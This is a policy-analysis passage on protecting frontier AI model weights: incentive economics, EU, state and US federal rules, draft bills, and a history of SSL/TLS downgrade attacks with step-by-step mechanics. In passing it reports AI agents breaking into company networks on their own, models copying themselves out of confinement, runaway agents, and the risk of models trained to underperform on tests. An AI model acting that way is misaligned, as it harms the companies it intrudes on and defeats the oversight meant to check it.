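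An example with two developers, A and B, illustrates this. As before, the programme costs each developer $300 million a year and saves it $120 million in expected losses from theft. Suppose also that each developer gains $250 million when the other adopts the programme, because fewer cheap copies of the other's model reach the market. If only one adopts it, suppose that security slows that developer down and it loses $200 million in sales to its faster rival.

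| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A gains $70 million, B gains $70 million | A loses $380 million, B gains $450 million |
| A does not adopt | A gains $450 million, B loses $380 million | No change for either |

Both developers do better if both adopt than if neither does. But whatever B does, A earns more by not adopting, and the same is true for B. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to start on the same day would solve the email providers' problem, but here each developer would still have a reason to break the agreement. They would need someone to check on them and impose a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, which is $380 million a year in this example.

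The figures in the table are invented, and different ones could give a different answer. If a theft would cost the developer much more, or if large customers refused to buy from a company with poor security, adopting the standard could be worthwhile whatever rivals did. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its unconditional promise suggest that at least one developer thinks its situation is closer to the one in the table. Anthropic still promises to match careful competitors, but that would help only if it could see how careful they were.

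The public benefit depends on how many developers adopt the standard. A state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever leading developer protects its weights least, so strong security at one company achieves much less if another company protects a comparable model less well.

Some parts of weight security also resemble Ozment and Schechter's protocols. The SL5 draft requires AI chips with security features that manufacturers do not yet offer, and a manufacturer pays for the design only once, however many customers want it. If the design cost $500 million, a single developer would probably refuse to pay for it, but five could pay $100 million each. Every buyer of the chip could then have the features at little extra cost, and if they did not slow the chip down, no developer would fall behind by using them. Joint orders for such hardware need much less policing than a promise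 to work slowly.

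## Which laws and government powers enforce AI security?

Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, already let a government fine a frontier developer over its security. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All four give the developer considerable discretion over how much protection is enough. The US federal government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use.

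### Publishing a plan or reaching a level

A law can require a developer to publish a security plan, or it can require the developer to meet a specified level of security. Suppose a developer publishes a plan to protect its model weights only against criminals, and a foreign intelligence service then steals them. The developer has complied with a law that only requires a plan, provided the plan was accurate and the developer followed it, but it has broken a law that requires developers to withstand state attackers.

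California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a plan, and they can now face financial penalties for breaking it. This goes further than the voluntary policies, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer may also weaken its plan later, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons when it narrowed its promise about insiders in 2025, so the same change would probably be lawful in California today.

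*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach. Regulating too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules.

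That is a good argument for waiting when nobody yet knows what works. It is weaker for basic security of model weights, because the experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about RAND's two lowest security levels. A legislature could require those measures now with little risk of getting them wrong. The case for waiting is stronger for protection against states, where the same experts disagreed fundamentally.

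| Law | Who must comply | Duty on weight security | Who checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | State officials, from published documents and reports | January 2026 |
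| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a set level of security. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty applies to any such model on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

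"Adequate" is vague by itself, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must at least cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory should expect given what its models can do or will soon be able to do.

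The named attackers roughly match those in RAND's SL3. States are not on the list, but they could count as expected attackers once a model is valuable enough to interest them. A developer that left states out would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. Signatories keep a register of every stored copy of the weights and encrypt them. They give access only to the people and software that need it, and review that access at least every six months. They run background checks on staff who could reach the weights, confine models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. It doesn't have to protect a model that is weaker than one anybody can download.

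Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duty in Article 55 applies even if they don't. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though signing does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised European standard would. Other developers have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

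The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and are the strongest penalties in the four laws. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, which is enough to influence whether it funds an expensive security programme. But the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, so it has just a few months' experience with them, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

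### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, but it does not prescribe any specific controls. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Whistleblowers may be the most important check on weight security, because a published plan reveals little about whether access lists are up to date.

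California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. In the invented example from the first section, a developer saved a net $180 million a year by skipping a security programme, so it would take 180 maximum fines a year to cancel the saving. The law probably works mainly through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit. Ziosi and her co-authors describe basic implementation choices that California still faces, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, so it is too early to judge how strictly the state will enforce the law.

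New York's law is similar to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has opened registration for large developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois addresses the main weakness of the other two, that companies mostly report on themselves. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan can't tell whether the plan was strong enough. That takes an outside standard, so the law's effect on the security of model weights will depend heavily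 on which standards auditors choose.

### One theft under four laws

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue sells a model in Europe and the United States, and on 1 March 2027 it discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the model's weights. The developer has signed the EU Code and followed its own published plans, and it knows of nobody injured by the theft.

| Law | What the developer has to do | By when |
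|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Report the theft to the AI Office, send updates, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | 6 March for the first report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report the theft if it counts as a "critical safety incident" | 4 March |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing, unless the theft leads to death or bodily injury, in which case it must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
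| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an annual independent audit, besides duties similar to California's | From 2028 for the audit |

California's SB 53 singles out the security of weights, but it counts their theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy agency that quietly uses a stolen model may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to it, so the state might not hear about the most serious kind of theft. New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's law before it took effect, so its reporting rule, which sets a shorter deadline, probably has the same gap.

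The definitions also affect which containment incidents are reportable. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents harmed companies but, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody, so most would probably fall outside California's definition. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model is reportable within five days, even if nobody is injured.

Reporting a theft does not mean that the developer broke the law. In California, compliance would depend on whether the company had followed its plan, and in this example it had. In Europe, the AI Office could also ask whether the plan was adequate, given how capable the model was and who was likely to want it.

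### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with what AI models can do to other people's computers, and much less with protecting the models themselves. It gives government agencies firm instructions and invites developers to cooperate.

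For new models, Section 3 of the order requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The state laws and the AI Act base their thresholds on the amount of computing, which a developer can work out before training starts. Under the order, a developer needs the government to tell it whether its model is covered, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

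The section also sets up a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also help the government choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before early access, which comes before the public launch. If a developer wanted to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government testing could start on 1 September. The order sets no minimum length for the tests and does not specify what happens if they go badly.

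Weight security comes up only in the terms of access, which call for appropriate cybersecurity and protection against insiders. These terms matter because each extra copy of a model creates another opportunity for theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. It also describes a separate presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing and technical support, but the memorandum sets no security level that companies must meet.

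Under its final clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

Under Section 4, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who used an AI agent to steal model weights would be an obvious target. The main computer crime statute generally requires intent, so it is hard to apply to a developer whose agent entered another company's network on its own.

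### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that it was complete. A White House official confirmed that the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. Two weeks later, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that the White House was not releasing the framework to the public.

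It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The uncertainty about sharing affects the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see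 it to write a law.

The case for keeping the tests secret is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. These reasons do not justify also keeping secret the deadlines, the procedure or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the design as well as the secrecy. The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors. They already have secure facilities and, unlike commercial evaluators, do not depend on developers' fees. Officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria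 for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, which matters because the whole review may last only 30 days.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, but here the public lost access altogether. One likely reason is that a company serving a huge number of people online cannot easily check everyone's nationality.

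The withdrawal was temporary. By December a newer model in the same line, Claude Fable 5.2, was among the strongest available to the public. But the episode showed developers that the government could have a finished product withdrawn at short notice without a new law.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked it to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

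### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government now in effect licenses the most capable models, because it influences which standards they must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. No single step creates a licence, but a company that has watched a competitor lose two products will hesitate to refuse a request. Conner adds that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so developers might also worry that politics would affect decisions about their models. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to one president having this power without public rules.

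The administration says that taking part is voluntary. The order's text supports this, and the Congressional Research Service described the scheme in July as "stopping short of formal licensing". A developer would not break any law by refusing to join. Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major models before and after their release.

Those agreements provided for access. In June, OpenAI went further and held back a public launch until officials were satisfied. We can't tell from one launch how much the treatment of Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government. But the incentive to wait for approval is clear enough, and by December observers were treating approval as normal practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing law would in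 effect formalise what the administration already does.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the largest American developers and models with strong hacking skills. It is harsher than an ordinary licence in one way. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, know when to expect a decision and can appeal against it. Here the threshold is classified, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court, although they could still challenge an export control under other laws.

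Officials could also use this power to enforce weight security by refusing to clear a model until its developer met a given Security Level. The order does not direct them to do so. If the unpublished framework does, outsiders can neither check a company's compliance with the requirement nor learn from it.

### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had produced several competing texts, but none was law.

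| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The developer writes a framework, and auditors judge whether it is adequate | Licensed private auditors | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations | Revised bill, no formal Republican sponsor |
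| MONITOR Act | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The government sets standards and can block a release | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Regulators choose a response to fit the threat | Regulators | House bill with sponsors from both parties |
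| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies set hazard levels and matching safeguards | Resident federal examiners | Policy outline from November |

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) builds on California's approach. It would give large developers a year to publish a framework that includes the security of unreleased weights. It would close California's reporting gap by counting any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Any loss of control over a model would also count. In the example above, the developer would have until 16 March to report the theft to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI).

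The penalty is also heavier, at $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that saved $180 million a year by skipping a security programme would owe that much in penalties after 180 days.

CAISI would license private auditors to check whether developers complied and whether their safeguards were adequate. The draft defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weak test for a very useful model. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is $1 billion. Yet a $300 million security programme that halved the risk would save an expected $500 million, so society would still want the developer to pay for it.

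The draft would also bring state laws on AI model development under federal control, and the section establishing the centre would expire three years after enactment. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, is now leading a revised FRONTIER Act. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who co-led the original version but has not formally joined the new one.

Congress has been divided over state laws all autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have overridden them and imposed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of such steps.

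A duty of care can give voluntary standards legal weight, even though it sets no fixed level of security. If most developers met SL3, for instance, a developer that didn't would struggle to argue that its security was reasonable. But a company may learn what "reasonable" means only after something has gone wrong. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory government standards and for states to keep the right to set stricter ones. Hashim and colleagues found in December that none of the three main bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would override stronger state laws.

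The proposed AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, it would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down completely. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. A shutdown would help with a runaway agent on the company's own machines, but not with weights that a thief had already copied.

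The bills mostly target the companies that develop models. OpenAI has urged governments to require security from a wider group, including the services that host models for others. This makes particular sense for weights, because a thief can copy them from a poorly protected host as easily as from the developer.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI more like nuclear material or dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels and decide which safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies with full access to their facilities and models. They would check, among other things, that each model's protection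 against theft matched its risk.

Of the proposals described here, the hazard scale would do the most to secure model weights. RAND's scale grades a developer's security by the attackers it can stop, but nobody has the authority to decide which models need which grade. A hazard scale would fill this gap and prevent companies from exempting a model by choosing their own threshold, which the SL5 draft allows.

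The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. That deadline is ambitious, given that ETSI needed about 11 months to turn a finished British text into a European standard. The agencies could probably meet it for the lower levels by borrowing from existing lists of controls. The top level, which includes defences against states, would be much harder to settle.

Resident examiners would also create a security risk, because they would add to the number of people who can get near the weights at every company. They would need to be vetted at least as thoroughly as the developer's own staff. Unlike an annual auditor, they could see controls in daily use and notice when people worked around them. The outline limits their work to national security, which should reduce the risk that an administration uses them to influence a model's political content.

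The third part of the framework covers AI used for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to test their systems independently and disclose known risks and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk or recklessly ignored warning signs could be liable for the harm. The aim is to close a gap in current law, where protections written for makers of conventional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail.

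The draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. The White House is moving faster on safety audits, a narrower measure. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, as the September accord envisaged.

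## What happened when Netscape and Microsoft wrote rival encryption protocols?

The web got its main security standard without a law requiring one. Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, designed a protocol called SSL to make online shopping safe, and Microsoft published a rival called PCT. Within about a year, both companies agreed to let the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) take over the standard. Old versions of the protocol and deliberately weakened keys kept causing security problems for 20 years, though mostly not because of the rivalry.

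### What a secure connection has to do

When someone sends a card number to a shop, the data passes through machines owned by strangers, who might read or change it. A secure connection has to keep the data private and reveal any tampering. It also has to confirm that the browser has reached the real shop, because encryption doesn't help if a thief is at the other end. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1997), a draft of the later standard, adds that no attacker should be able to alter the opening negotiation unnoticed.

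That negotiation is called a handshake. A simple version, from SSL 3.0 and early TLS, has five steps:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server sends its own random number, picks a method from the list, and supplies a certificate containing its public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the server can decrypt it.
3. The browser checks the certificate, makes up a secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
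4. Both sides compute the same session keys from the secret and the two random numbers.
5. Each side sends a fingerprint of the whole handshake as it saw it, protected with the new keys. If the fingerprints don't match, the connection ends.

The first messages travel unencrypted because the two sides have no shared key yet. An attacker between them could delete the strong methods from the browser's list so that the server picks a weak one. This is a downgrade attack, which makes two systems fall back to an older or weaker option both still support. The fingerprints should expose the change, because the list the browser sent is longer than the one the server received. But an attacker who can break the weak method fast enough can get the session keys and forge the fingerprints too, so the check is only as strong as the weakest method both sides will accept.

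### SSL 2.0 and its flaws

According to the website of BearSSL, an encryption library, Netscape never published SSL 1.0, and outside researchers apparently broke it as soon as they saw it. *The SSL Protocol* (Hickman, April 1995) specifies SSL 2.0. Netscape shipped SSL 2.0 in its browser that year and by July counted a million copies in use. SSL had become a de facto standard before any standards body had reviewed it.

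SSL 2.0 had no reliable check on the handshake, so an attacker could edit the list of encryption methods without being caught. It also used the same keys for encryption and for detecting tampering. US export rules limited encryption keys in products sold abroad to 40 bits, so the tamper check in those products was just as weak. A computer that tries a billion keys per second can get through all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years to get through all the 128-bit keys.

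SSL 2.0 also did not properly tie a secure connection to one site. Hallam-Baker (1996), writing from MIT on the cypherpunks mailing list, recalled that the programmer Simon Spero had built a relay to demonstrate this. A user could ask for one site and get Netscape's home page instead, while the browser still showed a secure connection.

### Microsoft's rival

On 27 September 1995, Microsoft announced PCT in a press release, which Hawk (1995) forwarded to the same list in *Microsoft & new Internet Security specs*. The company offered the specification free to all developers, planned to build it into Internet Explorer 2.0, and named seven firms that supported it.

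PCT built on SSL and fixed several of its faults. According to *The Private Communication Technology Protocol* (Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues, 1995), PCT used separate keys for the tamper check, and these keys could be much longer than the export rules allowed for encryption. It let both sides confirm that nobody had altered the negotiation. It also stopped an attacker who had broken a weakly encrypted session from posing as the same user in a strongly encrypted one.

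People at the time disagreed about why Microsoft wrote a rival protocol. Microsoft said it had learned a lot from designing a card-payment protocol with Visa and wanted to apply those lessons more widely. Hemming (1995), in *N$ SSL vs M$ PCT*, thought Microsoft wanted to "own" the market for internet security software. Hemming ran a small British company that had built its own SSL browser and server with some help from Netscape. A year later, Hallam-Baker gave nearly the opposite account, that Microsoft wanted to force Netscape to make SSL an open standard so that Netscape couldn't change it at will and shut Microsoft out.

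Microsoft was behind, so it could plausibly have wanted either to own the standard or to make sure that nobody did. Owning it would have been best for Microsoft, but a standard that nobody owned was still much better than one owned by Netscape. Microsoft's conduct in April 1996 fits either motive. That month it published a draft of PCT 2.0 (Simon, 1996, *Microsoft Corporation's PCT Protocol*) and proposed merging the rival protocols.

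Hemming was also unimpressed by Microsoft's technical arguments. He granted that an attacker might tamper with the negotiation to force weak encryption, but replied that products shouldn't include such "crippleware" in the first place. He was right about that, but products did include it, and 20 years later researchers used this kind of tampering to break the encryption on connections to a large part of the web.

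Having two protocols caused only modest problems at first. A server could support both, because PCT marked its messages differently. A browser had to send the first message and, as Hemming pointed out, there was no way to negotiate between the protocols, so it had to guess which one to use. Only Microsoft's own browser and server software adopted PCT, so SSL remained the common choice.

### How the IETF took over

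Netscape went to the IETF before Microsoft published PCT. In July 1995, Netscape's Taher Elgamal proposed a working group on SSL, according to the session's minutes, *Secure Socket Layer BOF (SSL)* (Fernandez, 1995). Elgamal already had a revised draft that checked the whole negotiation for tampering, one of the fixes Microsoft would advertise in September. Some attendees doubted that Netscape would accept changes from the group. The attendees agreed to form it anyway, partly because Netscape would otherwise go ahead alone with a protocol that could dominate the market.

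The group didn't meet until June 1996. By then Netscape had published a complete redesign, *SSL Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1995), and Microsoft was promoting its merged protocol. Stephens, a program manager at Microsoft, offered to arrange a one-day meeting to draft it (Stephens, 1996).

Tim Dierks, who had written Netscape's reference version of SSL 3.0 under contract, described years later how the two companies reached an agreement. People in the industry did not want the protocol to split, so Dierks's employer, a small firm called Consensus Development, hosted a meeting, where Barbara Fox represented Microsoft. Both companies agreed to support the IETF taking over the protocol and developing it in an open process, and Dierks became one of the editors. He gave no date, but W3C's index of the group's 1996 mailing list shows notes from a meeting on 29 May, which may be the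 one he meant. His account is less reliable on timing than on the agreement itself, since he at first misremembered how long SSL 2.0 had been in use and accepted a reader's correction.

People take part in the IETF as individuals, unlike in ISO, where each country has a vote. Anyone can submit a draft, and a working group settles its text by consensus, without a formal vote. According to *Internet TAO* (Fox, 2002), a published draft goes through a few rounds in which others comment and the editors revise it. The working group's chair then asks an area director, who oversees the groups in one field, to take the text to the IETF's steering group, which can demand changes before the text becomes a published standard.

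At its first meeting, the group chose SSL 3.0 as its starting point, according to the chair's report, *Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF* (Treese, 1996). *TLS WG Minutes* (Thayer and Zamick, 1996) records that about 300 people came to the second meeting, in December, and that 30 to 40 of them said they had read the documents. Dierks presented ten changes to SSL 3.0, and several people objected that some of them were not minor. The area director, Jeff Schiller, warned that the steering group could disband a group that made no progress. The objectors withdrew, apparently in part because of this pressure, and the decision was unanimous.

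The changes included a better formula for the tamper check and the removal of an encryption technology with a secret design. According to Dierks, the group also had to change something, and rename the protocol, so that the IETF would not seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. Dierks called the result, TLS 1.0, "really SSL 3.1" and thought the whole business looked silly in retrospect. The group had planned to submit its text in February 1997, but the standard did not come out until 1999.

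### Keys that were weak on purpose

The US government restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. Software companies complied by adding "export-grade" methods, which used 40-bit keys for encryption and keys of at most 512 bits for exchanging secrets. American servers had to work with foreign browsers, so they supported both strong and weak methods. The IETF kept the weak methods in TLS 1.0 in 1999, a year before the government relaxed the rules. Browsers eventually stopped requesting them, so it seemed harmless that many servers still offered them.

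The FREAK attack, described in *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), showed that support for export-grade encryption was not harmless. The browser requests ordinary RSA, the method used in the handshake above, and an attacker on the network changes the request to export-grade RSA. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key. Browsers should reject a key they did not request, but a bug made many accept it.

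The attacker then recovers the private half of the temporary key by factoring a 512-bit number. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost at about $100. The factoring takes hours, but many servers reused the same temporary key for days, so an attacker could break it once and impersonate the site repeatedly.

On 3 March 2015, when researchers announced FREAK, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. A week later, 6.5% did, according to Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). The blog post *Attack of the week* (2015) noted that most of the affected servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies that serve copies of other people's websites. A few companies could therefore fix a large part of the problem in days. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the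 same week.

Logjam, published two months later, attacks Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a secret. In an example with small numbers, the server and browser publicly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. The server secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The browser secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but has to work out one of the secret exponents to get the shared 2. That is easy with a prime of 23 and infeasible with one of, say, 2,048 bits.

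Export rules limited the prime to 512 bits. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed that most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime. They spent a week preparing for each prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 92% used one of two primes, because those primes came built into server software.

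The attacker downgrades the connection much as in FREAK, but Logjam needs no bug in the browser. The server's signature covers the numbers it sends but not the encryption method, so the browser can't detect that the server has selected export-grade encryption. The browser's only defence is to refuse short primes, and browser makers began adding this restriction after the discovery.

Export-grade methods also survived in SSL 2.0, which some servers still supported two decades after Netscape replaced it. In the 2016 DROWN attack, an attacker queries such a server over SSL 2.0 to decrypt traffic recorded from a modern TLS connection. This works even if no browser has used SSL 2.0 for years. Adrian found that 10% of web servers with trusted certificates still supported SSL 2.0, but 22% were vulnerable because many shared a key with another server that supported it.

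### Browsers that tried again with an older version

POODLE, from October 2014, relied on a browser workaround rather than on export rules. In TLS, the browser normally offers the newest version it supports, the server may answer with an older one, and the final fingerprints protect the choice from tampering. But some badly written servers failed when offered a version they did not support. Browser makers worked around this by having the browser retry with successively older versions.

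*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the "downgrade dance". A browser cannot tell a faulty server from an attacker who blocks the first few connection attempts, so anyone who controls the network can make it fall back to SSL 3.0. Benaloh and colleagues at Microsoft had warned of a related danger in 1995. They said that compatibility with SSL version 2 would undo the new version's tamper check, because an attacker could change the version number.

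Once the browser is using SSL 3.0, the attacker exploits the way it fills out messages. Many encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, and add padding when a message does not fill the last one. SSL 3.0 specifies only the final byte of the padding, which gives its length, and the tamper check does not cover the padding at all. An attack on a login cookie (a short code that keeps a user logged in) goes as follows:

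1. A malicious web page makes the victim's browser send many requests to, for example, a bank. The attacker adjusts their length so that the last block is all padding and an unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.
2. The attacker replaces the last block with a copy of that earlier block.
3. The server decrypts it and looks at the final byte. It usually finds the wrong value and rejects the message, but about once in 256 tries the value happens to be right.
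4. When the server accepts, the attacker knows what the final byte decrypted to, and can combine this with encrypted bytes already seen on the network to calculate the byte of the cookie.

Recovering a 16-character cookie therefore takes about 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests, which a script can send without the user noticing. TLS 1.0 made a small but important change from SSL 3.0 by specifying the content of every padding byte, so the same attack fails against software that checks those bytes.

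Most secure sites were exposed at the time. Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reported a scan in which 96.9% of the secure sites among the million most popular still supported SSL 3.0, 15 years after its successor appeared. Only 1,186 of about 560,000 sites, or roughly 0.2%, offered nothing newer.

The researchers recommended turning off SSL 3.0, or at least having browsers add a signal to any repeated connection attempt. A server that supports a newer version can then refuse the connection, because a genuine browser should not have needed to fall back. Support for SSL 3.0 fell quickly once the attack was public, dropping to 60.6% by November in a regular survey reported by Ristić. By then, Chrome had also stopped falling back to it.

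### What was to blame?

| Attack | Popular sites exposed | Servers with trusted certificates exposed | Old feature it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE, 2014 | 96.9% | 98% | SSL 3.0 |
| FREAK, 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | Export-grade RSA |
| Logjam, 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% or 4.9% | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman |
| DROWN, 2016 | 25% | 22% | SSL 2.0 and its export-grade encryption |

The first three rows count servers that supported the old feature, so they overstate how many connections an attacker could have broken. For example, the FREAK attack also needed a faulty browser. The paper on Logjam gives two different figures for trusted servers.

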